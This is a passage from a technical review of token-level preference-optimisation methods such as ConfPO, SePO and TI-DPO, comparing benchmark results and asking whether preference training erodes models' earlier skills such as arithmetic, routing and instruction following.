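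The losses are larger than one would expect if the mask merely selected uninformative tokens. Forty per cent of UltraFeedback is about 24,000 pairs, and ConfPO's random mask still raised Mistral-Base from 4.8% to 23.3%. A poorly trained oracle may select tokens that are systematically wrong, which could be worse than selecting at random, but SePO's experiments did not include a random mask for comparison. Whatever the cause, the thresholds allow little of the saving that Theorem 2 was meant to justify, especially for the larger policy.

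The policy also scored higher with larger oracles. Pythia 6.9B started at 5.0% and reached only about 5.7% with the smallest oracle, which had 70 million parameters. With a 410-million-parameter oracle, it reached 13.0%, slightly above DPO's 12.8%, although the policy was 16.8 times larger than the oracle. The 1.4-billion-parameter oracle added another 1.8 points.

### Later tests by other groups

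Two other groups have since rerun SePO with newer models, and neither found the clear lead that Yang and colleagues reported. *T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and preference pairs made from the model's own answers. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used both that model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with similar data. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the Arena-Hard win rate, in percent.

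| Rerun | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.0 / 35.9 | 52.5 / 33.1 | 48.5 / 33.1 |
| 2026, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.4 / 34.9 | 48.5 / 32.8 | 50.7 / 35.1 |
| 2026, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.7 / 52.1 | 47.8 / 51.6 | 50.6 / 52.3 |

In the 2024 rerun, SePO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 2.8 points lower on Arena-Hard. In the 2026 reruns, SePO was within a point of DPO throughout, and most of the differences were within the stated uncertainties of about 0.7 points. SimPO was 4 points ahead of SePO on AlpacaEval 2 in 2024 but about 2 to 3 points behind in 2026, so even the ranking of the baselines depends on the set-up.

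The most worrying result appears in a footnote, where Zhou and colleagues report that they also trained Gemma-2-9B with SePO. Despite extensive tuning, the model degenerated severely and produced no reasonable results on either benchmark. DPO and SimPO improved the same model, so the starting point wasn't the cause. A model that can no longer write sensible answers has presumably lost most of its other skills too. Both groups were promoting their own methods and had less reason to tune SePO well, but Zhou and colleagues did search the recommended range of settings.

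Zhou and colleagues also found that token scores like SePO's can be useful without masking any tokens. They kept the full DPO loss and used rewards from a DPO-trained model to push individual tokens up or down. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 47.0% to 49.8% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 35.9% to 36.9%. The scores therefore seem to contain some information about which tokens matter, even if dropping 70% of tokens isn't the best way to use it.

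Saini and colleagues propose an even simpler mask, which removes the most frequent token types, such as commas and "the", from the DPO loss and requires no oracle. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, masking about 50 types gave a length-controlled win rate of 53.1%, against 50.4% for DPO. Masking about 25 gave 48.2%, and about 100 gave 42.7%. The 2.7-point gain at the best setting is weak evidence for the idea behind the mask, because a modest change in the mask moves the score by 5 to 10 points.

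Nobody in these comparisons reran ConfPO. Saini and colleagues cite it without testing it, and Huang and colleagues tested TI-DPO instead. Their paper shows how much scores depend on the set-up. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, SimPO's length-controlled scores were 32.3% on Llama-3-Base and 56.8% on Llama-3-Instruct, whereas Yoon and colleagues measured 27.0% and 48.8% from the same starting models. These differences of about 5 and 8 points are several times ConfPO's gains, so only comparisons within a single study are informative.

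### ConfPO's plot of win rate against KL divergence

The evidence that ConfPO reduces over-optimisation comes from two plots, one for each base model. Each point is a model trained with different settings, plotted by its squared KL divergence from the reference model (horizontal axis) and how well the judge rated it (vertical axis). Over-optimisation appears as a hump, where ratings rise and then fall as divergence grows. ConfPO's curve lies above SimPO's for both base models.

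At a given divergence, the judge rates ConfPO's answers higher. Squaring the divergence stretches the axis but doesn't change which curve is higher. It is harder to say whether ConfPO over-optimises less, because a curve can be higher everywhere and still fall just as steeply after its peak. In that case, the method would have improved the answers without making further training any safer. Yoon and colleagues list the effect on over-optimisation among the questions that need more investigation.

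The plot doesn't measure retention of skills, because neither axis measures a skill. Two policies can be equally far from the reference model when one has changed its tone and the other has become worse at arithmetic. The final ConfPO models also may not be closer to their starting points than the final SimPO models. Yoon and colleagues could have tested retention by plotting GSM8K accuracy against the same divergence. A higher curve for ConfPO would mean that it loses less arithmetic ability at the same divergence.

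### SePO's test on older preference data

In the SePO experiment closest to a retention test, Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B on HH-RLHF, an early preference dataset with relatively low-quality answers, and compared the result with the original model. SePO used a TinyLLaMA oracle and 30% of the tokens.

| | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.0 | 8.4 |
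| DPO | 10.63 | 7.42 |
| IPO | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| RRHF | 11.7 | 7.82 |
| SimPO | 11.39 | 7.5 |
| SePO | 13.63 | 8.81 |

SePO was the only method that improved the model, and the other four made it worse on both benchmarks. The comparison includes the model's score before training, which a retention test needs, and it covers the realistic risk that training on weak data can degrade a strong model. If the result holds up, SePO preserved the general quality of the model's answers better than methods that train on all tokens.

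The individual changes are small, however. With 500 queries, an Arena-Hard win rate near 13% has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, which is about as large as SePO's gain of 1.6 points and DPO's loss of 1.4. SePO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 is only 0.4 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to over-optimisation, but the table has only one score per method after training, so the models may instead have got worse from the start because the chosen answers were poorer than what they could already write. The experiment also doesn't test whether a lower learning rate or fewer updates would have protected DPO equally well.

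Preference benchmarks measure the same skill that preference training targets, which is writing answers that a judge prefers. Even on Arena-Hard, clearer or more complete answers could easily mask a moderate loss in arithmetic.

### Mathematics and coding on MT-Bench

Yang and colleagues also split the MT-Bench scores by subject, which gives a rough view of separate skills. SePO scored best in seven of ten comparisons on writing, role-play, extraction and question answering, but in only four of ten on mathematics and coding. The weakness is mostly in mathematics, where SePO led on one of five models. In coding, it led on three and tied with DPO on a fourth.

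| Policy | Maths: before | Best rival | SePO | Coding: before | Best rival | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA-Chat 1.1B | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 2.35 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.27 | 1.60 | 2.38 | 1.80 | 2.41 | 2.50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.48 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 1.75 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 1.45 | 3.50 | 2.85 | 1.95 | 2.85 | 3.10 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 3.15 | 4.30 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 3.77 | 3.95 |

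Yang and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding need coherent reasoning from one token to the next. A policy that trains on only 30% of the tokens still reads the rest as context, but it receives no direct training on most of the reasoning steps, while a policy that trains on all the tokens can learn the whole chain. If they are right, the mathematics score should rise as the share of kept tokens grows. Yang and colleagues could have checked this with the models from their experiment with 25 combinations, but they report only AlpacaEval 2 scores for those models.

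SePO's weakness looks less like an alignment tax when the models' scores are compared with those before training. Four of the five models improved in both subjects, and only TinyLLaMA declined, by 0.1 points in each. MT-Bench has just ten questions per category, so a difference of a point or two on one answer could account for that decline. Most of the models also scored so low in mathematics before training that they had little skill to lose.

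The largest apparent loss is in question answering, where LLaMA2-Chat-7B fell from 7.87 to 7.53 with SePO and to between 6.16 and 6.98 with the other methods. However, the starting score is doubtful, because it would put the model's average over the eight categories before training at about 5.8, whereas the table lists 4.48. If the listed average is correct, the question-answering score before training was about 4.3, and every method improved it.

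Capability benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions would settle such doubts, and other studies of preference training have used them. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tested models on ten benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, and found that all the methods it compared could cause some degradation by the end of the fifth training epoch. *GAW-PO* tested three token-weighting methods, including TI-DPO, against their SFT starting point on mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, but it did not test ConfPO or SePO.

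## Capability scores reported by the methods' authors

Of the three main token-level methods, only TI-DPO comes with scores on capability benchmarks. Yang and colleagues compared it with twelve other training methods, including SFT alone, on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The six tests include GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

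### TI-DPO's main results

The scores below are percentages averaged over the three models, for seven of the thirteen methods. TPO is a preference method that works on whole answers.

| | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 22.7 | 55.5 | 70.5 | 56.7 |
| DPO | 65.3 | 69.3 | 61.0 | 24.0 | 56.7 | 70.0 | 57.7 |
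| SimPO | 63.5 | 64.7 | 58.2 | 21.8 | 54.2 | 64.7 | 54.5 |
| TPO | 68.3 | 72.7 | 63.7 | 27.7 | 59.0 | 72.7 | 60.7 |
| TIS-DPO | 69.3 | 70.5 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 62.5 | 74.0 | 61.1 |
| GRPO | 70.7 | 75.7 | 64.3 | 28.0 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 62.1 |
| TI-DPO | 70.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 26.0 | 62.0 | 75.7 | 62.3 |

TI-DPO scores higher than SFT in every column, so these scores show no alignment tax. But plain DPO had almost none either. It scored a point higher than SFT on average and fell below it in only one of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. TI-DPO's 4.6-point lead over DPO is therefore nearly all new skill rather than skill that DPO had destroyed. Because DPO lost so little, this experiment can't show much about how well TI-DPO protects existing skills.

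The one exception is IFEval on Mistral. DPO lowered the SFT model's score from 54 to 50, while TI-DPO raised it to 59. Of the other preference-trained models with separate Mistral scores, only the GRPO model scored above SFT, at 56. This is consistent with a reduced tax, but it is a single result on about 500 prompts, where each score has a sampling error of about 2 points. IFEval also tests instruction following, which is close to what preference training teaches.

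Averaged across models, SimPO scores below SFT on all six tests, with the largest drops on IFEval (5.8 points) and GSM8K (3.3 points). The GSM8K drop came entirely from the two larger models, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored below SFT only on IFEval. These results matter for ConfPO and SePO because their loss functions resemble SimPO's. TI-DPO scores higher than SimPO, but it builds on DPO, so its lead doesn't show that choosing or weighting tokens would have prevented SimPO's drops.

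Yang and colleagues acknowledge that TI-DPO trails GRPO and TPO on tests of knowledge and reasoning. It scores below GRPO on MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA, but in the main table it scores below TPO only on GPQA. Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on the logical consistency of a whole answer, which favours methods that optimise whole answers. This is plausible, since SePO was also weakest in mathematics. But GRPO differs from TI-DPO in much more than the unit it optimises, since it learns from answers that the policy samples during training.

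### What the ablations explain

Yang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to see which ones matter. They report scores for six broad categories instead of named benchmarks. The table shows three of these and the average of all six.

| | Maths | Code | Instruction following | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.7 | 28.0 | 51.5 | 54.0 |
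| Full TI-DPO | 80.7 | 33.0 | 63.5 | 60.7 |
| No Gaussian prior | 79.7 | 31.5 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| No triplet loss | 79.0 | 31.0 | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| Uniform weights | 78.2 | 29.0 | 58.0 | 56.6 |
| Random weights | 77.8 | 28.5 | 55.0 | 55.2 |

The token weights seem to contribute most. Making them uniform removes about 4 of the 6.7 points gained, while dropping the triplet loss or the prior removes a little over 2. Random weights do worse than uniform ones, much as ConfPO's random mask did worse than training on all tokens. But the paper doesn't specify whether the uniform weights add up to the same total as the original ones. If they don't, making them uniform also changes how strongly the model trains.

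The gradient scores matter less in the sensitivity test, where the prior alone came within 1.2 points of the full mixture on GSM8K and 1.1 points on IFEval. These results match those of the 3-billion-parameter model in the main experiment, where DPO scored about 2 points below the full mixture on GSM8K and about 4 points below it on IFEval. Most of the improvement over DPO on IFEval, and nearly half of that on GSM8K, therefore didn't require the gradient scores.

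Neither test shows which component protects existing skills, because even with random weights the model finished above its starting score in all six categories. The ablations explain only how large the gains were.

### The label-noise test

Yang and colleagues also trained with increasing shares of wrong preference labels. They describe the measure only as "accuracy", but the scores without this noise equal the GSM8K averages in the main table, so they probably tested the same three models on GSM8K.

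| Share of wrong labels | DPO | TPO | TI-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 72.7 | 73.0 |
| 10% | 67.5 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| 20% | 64.8 | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| 40% | 60.1 | 65.7 | 68.3 |

If so, this is the paper's best evidence on retention. SFT scored 68.0% on GSM8K. With 40% of the labels wrong, DPO now had a real alignment tax, scoring 7.9 points below SFT. TPO scored 2.3 points below SFT, while TI-DPO stayed slightly above it.

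TI-DPO may have achieved this result by filtering out misleading tokens, as Yang and colleagues intend, or by changing the model less. When 40% of labels are wrong, the correct and incorrect ones largely cancel out, and a policy that learned nothing would stay at 68.0%, almost exactly where TI-DPO ended. A preference score for the same models would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't give one. Running DPO with a lower learning rate would also have been a useful control.

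### How reliable are the scores?

TI-DPO ranks first in its paper's main table, but its per-model scores put it behind GRPO. The paper gives per-model scores for ten of the methods, and for nine of them these average to the figures in the main table. TI-DPO's average to 69.3 on MMLU, 72.3 on GSM8K and 25.3 on GPQA, each about 0.7 below the main table. This lowers its overall average to 61.9, compared with 62.1 for GRPO. GRPO also has the higher average on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, and the two tie on Llama-3.2-3B.

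TI-DPO's reported gains over DPO are also inconsistent. An appendix lists them as 4.7 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on GPQA, but the main table implies 3.7 and 2.0, and the separate scores imply 3.0 and 1.3. The appendix's conclusion that TI-DPO helps most on tasks where the token weights are concentrated may not hold if the smaller gains are correct.

The list of final settings also conflicts with the sensitivity test. The list gives the TDPO penalty a weight of 0.5, but the run that matches the main table's scores of 73.0 on GSM8K and 75.7 on IFEval used 0.3. The run with 0.5 scored 72.6 and 75.2. The value of 0.3 was the best of the four tried, so Yang and colleagues may have chosen it using the benchmarks they report.

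The numbers are also more regular than measured scores usually are:

- Of the 180 separate scores, 177 are multiples of 0.5. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so one attempt at each can produce 67.7% or 68.3% but not the 68.0% listed for TI-DPO. Yang and colleagues must have rounded such scores or averaged over several attempts.
- On Llama-3.2-3B, DPO is exactly one point above SFT on five of the six tests, and KTO is exactly one point above DPO on the same five.
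- TI-DPO's lead over DPO is 4 points on MMLU and 6 points on HumanEval for all three models, although a single HumanEval score has a sampling error of nearly 4 points.
- In the ablation table, the gains of the full method over the starting model are 2, 3, 8, 5, 12 and 10 points. The starting scores have decimals, so six whole-number gains would occur by chance about once in a million times.

Rounding could explain some of this, but it is hard to see how it would produce equal steps across unrelated tests. In a table on the variety of answers, the share of distinct four-word sequences is lower than the share of distinct word pairs for every method, for example 0.84 and 0.93 for TI-DPO. On the usual definition this is impossible for answers of ordinary length, because any repeated four-word sequence also contains a repeated pair.

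Mistral's GPQA scores, between 3% and 9%, can't be ordinary accuracies either, since guessing would get about 25% right. They may come from a scale that sets the score for guessing at zero. The Llama models' scores, between 27% and 39%, look like ordinary accuracies, and averaging scores from the two scales would make little sense.

None of the capability scores has an error bar. In the documentation published with the code, gracefulning warns that results can differ between runs even with a fixed seed, so repeated runs would have been worthwhile.

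The paper doesn't name its preference dataset. The code includes three (Anthropic's HH conversations, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and pairs from StackExchange), but the documentation presents them only as quick-start examples and leaves benchmark evaluation to outside tools. The source of the gains is therefore unclear. If the preference pairs included worked mathematics or programming problems, a higher score on GSM8K or HumanEval could come from training on similar tasks rather than from the token weights.

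The broad finding that DPO didn't reduce these models' scores may still be right, because it doesn't depend on differences of a point or two. The ranking of TI-DPO against GRPO and much of the ablation do depend on differences that small.

### SimPO's own capability results

Two years before TI-DPO's conference paper, Meng and colleagues compared models trained with SimPO, DPO and seven other preference methods to the SFT models they started from. Each table cell gives the score before preference training, then after DPO and after SimPO. The average also covers ARC, HellaSwag and Winograd, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns.

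| Starting model | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 / 21.8 / 22.2 | 60.1 / 58.5 / 59.2 | 40.4 / 53.1 / 50.7 | 57.3 / 59.2 / 59.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 / 40.3 / 35.3 | 60.4 / 60.5 / 60.5 | 66.8 / 66.7 / 68.4 | 65.5 / 65.9 / 65.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 / 38.7 / 31.5 | 64.9 / 64.3 / 64.0 | 45.3 / 53.5 / 59.5 | 62.3 / 63.5 / 63.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 / 49.8 / 50.7 | 67.1 / 66.9 / 65.6 | 51.7 / 59.0 / 60.7 | 66.9 / 65.9 / 65.3 |

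DPO and SimPO both lowered the GSM8K scores of all four models, although DPO's effect on Mistral-Instruct was negligible. Llama-3-Instruct's score fell by 18 points with SimPO and 19 with DPO. Scores on MMLU, which measures knowledge, barely changed, and TruthfulQA scores mostly improved. The average over all six tests rose for three of the four models, so the average alone does not show the drop in arithmetic.

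SimPO training lowered Llama-3-Instruct's GSM8K score from 68.7% to 50.7% but raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 44.7%. A gain on a preference benchmark therefore does not show that a model has kept its earlier skills.

Some of the drop on GSM8K may reflect the form of the answers rather than weaker arithmetic. Meng and colleagues list a mismatch in chat templates, the formatting that marks conversational turns, as one possible cause, along with the training data and the settings. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution and a final number in a form the scorer recognises, whereas the other five tests can be scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed options. A model that has learned a more conversational style could therefore lose points on GSM8K alone. The paper doesn't separate the effect of answer format from a loss of arithmetic ability.

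Another explanation they consider is likelihood displacement, which could hinder learning from mathematics pairs whose answers differ by a single token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". If so, adding an SFT term on the chosen answers should help. In a later run on Llama-3-Instruct, with preference labels from the stronger reward model ArmoRM, SimPO scored 55.7% on GSM8K without the term and 64.1% with it. The term recovered about two thirds of the loss from 68.7% but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 3 points.

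Results from the other methods give mixed support. CPO and SLiC-HF, which both include such a term, lowered GSM8K scores by at most about 2 points and raised Mistral-Base's score by about 5. But RRHF also includes one, and it lowered Mistral-Base's score from 28.1% to 4.8%. ORPO, which Meng and colleagues single out for retaining mathematical performance, raised the scores of both base models but lowered those of both instruct models by about 4 points.

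When the preference labels came from a different reward model, SimPO's win rate on Llama-3-Instruct rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, and its GSM8K score rose from 50.7% to 55.7%. Meng and colleagues changed $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at the same time, so the new labels may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a higher win rate doesn't have to come with a further loss in arithmetic ability.

### Do the two papers agree?

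Results from two papers show that SimPO can damage arithmetic. GSM8K scores fell for all four of Meng and colleagues' models and for two of the three in the TI-DPO paper, with no change for the third. SimPO also lost far more than DPO on commonsense tests in RoPO's comparison, which suggests that it can harm existing skills.

SimPO raised TruthfulQA scores by 2 to 14 points in its own paper but lowered them by 1.3 on average in the TI-DPO paper. DPO lowered GSM8K scores on every model in the SimPO paper and raised them on every model in the TI-DPO paper. The models belong to the same families but are different versions, and the training data may also differ. These results don't establish whether DPO in general has an alignment tax on arithmetic. TI-DPO's results come from a set-up in which DPO had almost no alignment tax, so they don't show how TI-DPO would do in one where DPO loses 19 points.

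TI-DPO can't be ranked against ConfPO and SePO from the methods' own papers, because it shares no reported benchmark with either. The documentation for TI-DPO's code lists Arena-Hard and MT-Bench among the paper's benchmarks, but the paper gives no separate scores for them. The methods' leads over SimPO aren't comparable either, because TI-DPO's lead is in correct answers and the other two methods' leads are in a judge's preferences. SimPO's own results show that these two measures can move in opposite directions.

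Yoon and colleagues could easily have tested whether training only on low-confidence tokens, as ConfPO does, reduces the drop in GSM8K scores that SimPO is known to cause. They used the same four settings as Meng and colleagues, so scores before and after DPO and SimPO already existed for all four starting models. They only needed to run GSM8K on the four ConfPO models.

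## Studies that measure skills before and after preference training

A model's earlier skills may stay intact, drop by a point or two, or collapse when its preference score or reward margin rises. In the studies that measured this, the outcome depended most clearly on task format and the content of the preference pairs, while model size had no consistent effect. In one study, earlier skills declined slightly less with ConfPO and TI-DPO than with plain DPO, and more with SePO.

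### Equivalence tests on three structured tasks

Researchers usually compare scores before and after training with a significance test, which asks whether the data rule out no change at all. With few training runs or few questions, such a test can easily miss a real loss, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean that a skill survived. An equivalence test turns the question round. The researcher fixes a tolerance $\delta$ in advance and concludes that a skill survived only if the data rule out a change larger than $\delta$ in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and both succeed exactly when

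$$\mathrm{CI}_{90\%}(\Delta) \subset (-\delta,\, \delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy and $\mathrm{CI}_{90\%}$ its 90% confidence interval.

Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with the RPO objective eight times, using a different random seed each time and adjusting only 0.034% of the model's parameters. Each of the three tasks had 160 questions about company filings. In the extraction task, the model copies a stock ticker, a section and a date from a passage. In the second task, it writes a tool call in JSON, a structured data format, and in the routing task it assigns a query one of five labels. Yuan set the tolerance at 5 points before starting the main runs. To pass, a task needed an interval within that tolerance both across runs and across questions, and at least seven of the eight runs had to stay within 5 points.

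| | Before (%) | After (%) | Change | Interval across runs | Interval across questions | Runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON tool calls | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

Extraction passed. For JSON tool calls, both intervals exclude zero, so the loss is real. One of them extends just past −5, so Yuan could not show that the loss was tolerable. Routing failed by a wide margin, and its loss varied from 17 to 45 points between runs, so a single training run could have given a badly misleading estimate.

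The preference data offer a partial explanation. In 378 of the 549 training pairs, the chosen answer is a long analysis and the rejected one is a shorter version without its numbers and dates. In the other 171, the two answers are tool calls that differ only in the name of the tool. Yuan tentatively suggests that performance on a task drops more the further the task's format is from the long prose found in most of the pairs, so tasks that require only a routing label would be affected most.

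Other features of the data complicate this account. Extraction held up without matching pairs, perhaps because at least 81 of its 160 questions concerned a company and filing section that the pairs also drew on. Performance fell more on the JSON task than on extraction, even though the JSON task had matching pairs. Three tasks are too few to separate these influences, but they show that one training run can leave one skill almost unchanged and reduce another by a third.

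### When a change of format looks like a lost skill

Partway through Yuan's training runs, extraction accuracy appeared to fall from 97.5% to 61.6%. The scorer required an exact match, and the model had started to write "1" or "7A" where the answer key had "Item 1" or "Item 7A". When the scorer accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%. Yuan had noticed the problem in a pilot run and settled on the new scoring rule before the main runs. By the end of training, only 9% of the answers used the short form.

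Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found an even larger gap between strict and flexible scoring on GSM8K. Before any further training, the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 10.7% when the scorer required the standard answer format and 62.9% when it extracted the number more flexibly. Small changes in answer formatting could therefore move a model's strict score by tens of points. Scores under both rules, before and after training, would show how much of the large GSM8K drops that Meng and colleagues measured for Llama-3-Instruct came from worse arithmetic.

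A change of format can still cause errors. For example, a program that looks up "Item 1" in a database will fail if the model outputs only "1". A developer can fix that with a line of code, but a lost skill needs retraining. More lenient scoring would not have solved the problem on the routing task, because at the end of training 10.6% of the answers were not valid labels and a further 25.8% were valid labels for the wrong category.

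### Preference training compared with instruction fine-tuning

Three structured tasks cover a small part of what a model can do. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, assembled 28 benchmarks into a much broader test and sorted them into three groups:

- **CAN** is what a model can do when the prompt is ideal, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and working in several languages.
- **WILL** is what it does by default, including how readily it answers, how much it covers and how long its answers are.
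- **HOW** is how reliably it carries out instructions, for example when it has to keep to an output format, use tools or remember commitments over several turns.

The researchers ran the test on seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They tested the models before and after further training on legal or medical data mixed with general data. Each result is the percentage change from the model's starting score.

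Instruction fine-tuning, which is SFT on examples of instructions and answers, lowered scores by an average of 12.7%, against about 2.5% for DPO, when both methods used the same amount and mix of data, learning rate and batch size. Even with the same settings, the two methods may change a model by different amounts. But DPO also caused less forgetting in the main experiments, where Thede and colleagues chose learning rates that gave both methods similar performance on the legal and medical tasks.

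The "DPO" in this comparison may be RPO. The training settings include an RPO weight of 0.2, which suggests that the loss contained an SFT term on the chosen answers. If so, plain DPO could have lost more than the low figure reported.

DPO's small average also includes some larger losses. Models largely kept their factual knowledge and skills such as mathematics and coding, but scores on multilingual tests fell by about 9% in the worst-affected model families. After training on legal data, Llama models became 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests, and Qwen models became 5.3% worse at using tools. A narrow set of benchmarks can miss such changes. After the same training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. The test also counts shorter answers as drift, though some users would welcome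 them.

Applying DPO after instruction fine-tuning restored some of the ability that the models had lost during fine-tuning. For the Llama models, the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Because the skill came back so easily, it had probably not disappeared, and the fine-tuning may have changed only the models' default behaviour.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also points to the earlier training stage as the main source of loss. The model first learned new facts through continued pretraining on text, then had preference training. On the reading dataset QuALITY, about 90% of the drop in the model's average score across six benchmarks came from the first stage. But half of the data in the second stage were general preference pairs, added partly to protect existing skills, and the paper does not separate their effect from that of the loss function.

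### Does the reward margin track earlier skills?

Developers often monitor the reward margin during training because it takes no extra computation. In Yuan's runs, it was a poor indicator of the routing skill. The table gives averages over the eight runs.

| Reward margin | Correct labels (%) | Invalid labels (%) | Valid but wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.2 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| 1.09 | 81.6 | 0.7 | 17.7 |
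| 3.12 | 58.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| 5.13 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| 6.73 | 63.6 | 10.6 | 25.8 |

Nearly all the damage had happened by the time the margin reached 3. As the margin then more than doubled, accuracy recovered by 5 points because the model invented fewer labels, but its choice among the valid labels kept getting worse. Almost all of the margin came from the rejected answers, so a developer would not have noticed the damage by tracking the likelihood of the chosen answers either.

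The size of the margin also depends on technical details such as whether the base model's weights are compressed. Yuan trained adapters on a base model compressed to 4 bits. The final margin on the training pairs was 7.1 with the compressed weights, but 3.0 when the same adapters were used with the uncompressed weights. A threshold that works in one set-up may therefore not work in another.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, found that a higher reward margin can accompany weaker reasoning. He trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B with plain DPO at 13 values of $\beta$ between 0.0005 and 0.1, then tested the models with 14 short probes that each compare the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. For LLaMA-2-7B, the final reward margin correlated at −0.91 with the average score on the three logic probes, so choosing the model with the highest margin would have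 tended to select one of the weakest at logic. For Mistral-7B, the correlation was +0.27 on logic, −0.70 on output format and −0.64 on handling negation.

The correlation of −0.91 indicates a consistent relationship, not necessarily a large change in the logic score. Pollanen describes LLaMA-2-7B's logic score as flat across the whole range of $\beta$, and the score rests on only three probes. The paper gives no scores for the models before training, so its results show differences between trained models but do not establish that any of them lost a skill. Pollanen also reports that Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy peaked at $\beta = 0.02$ while its logic score was strongly negative, but the logic score listed there is −0.02, which is close to zero.

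Pollanen treats a higher $\beta$ as stronger pressure to follow the preferences, but in DPO's derivation a higher $\beta$ penalises movement away from the reference model more heavily. If his margins include the factor $\beta$, as reported margins usually do, they imply that the log-ratios of Mistral-7B's chosen and rejected answers differed by about 2,800 nats at the lowest $\beta$ and 83 at the highest. The models trained with the lowest $\beta$ values would then have moved furthest from the reference model, and training would have weakened as $\beta$ rose.

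Pollanen also tested whether training at a higher $\beta$ does lasting damage. Mistral-7B trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$ had an average logic score of +0.29 over five runs. When 200 steps at $\beta = 0.02$ came first, the score was −0.12. He concludes that the higher value did harm that later training could not undo. But the second group trained for twice as many steps, and without a comparison run of 400 steps at $\beta = 0.01$, the extra steps explain the result equally well.

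### When one preference follows another

A margin can be misleading even about the preference it measures. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one preference and then on another, using two preferences from each of four datasets in both orders. They measured the share of pairs for which the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one was larger than in the original model, with 50% meaning no learning.

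| Dataset | First preference | Then | First preference before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| HH | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 |
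| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4 | 84.1 |

The second round of training weakened the first preference in five cases, left it unchanged in one and slightly strengthened it in two. The two UltraFeedback preferences overlap so much that training on instruction following alone had already raised the honesty score to 84.3%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the very strong harmlessness signal persisted, but the weaker helpfulness signal did not. The average helpfulness margin doubled from 0.62 to 1.23, even though the share of pairs ranked correctly fell by 10 points. This can happen when a minority of pairs have very large margins.

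Bhandari and colleagues found little sign that forgetting occurs because the second preference directly opposes the first. The gradients of the two preferences were almost perpendicular, with average cosines between −0.007 and +0.028. If the same were true of skills such as arithmetic, removing the overlap between gradients would change the update very little, which is hard to reconcile with the benefit that Sun and colleagues obtained from gradient projection. But gradients computed on small batches are noisy, and noise makes two gradients look perpendicular even when the underlying directions conflict.

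The study measures preferences rather than skills in the usual sense. Its scores come from the log-probabilities of fixed answers, so the model never had to write its own. The results still show that the relation between the old and new objectives affects what the model retains, and that the order of training can matter.

### Training data, model size and the choice of variant

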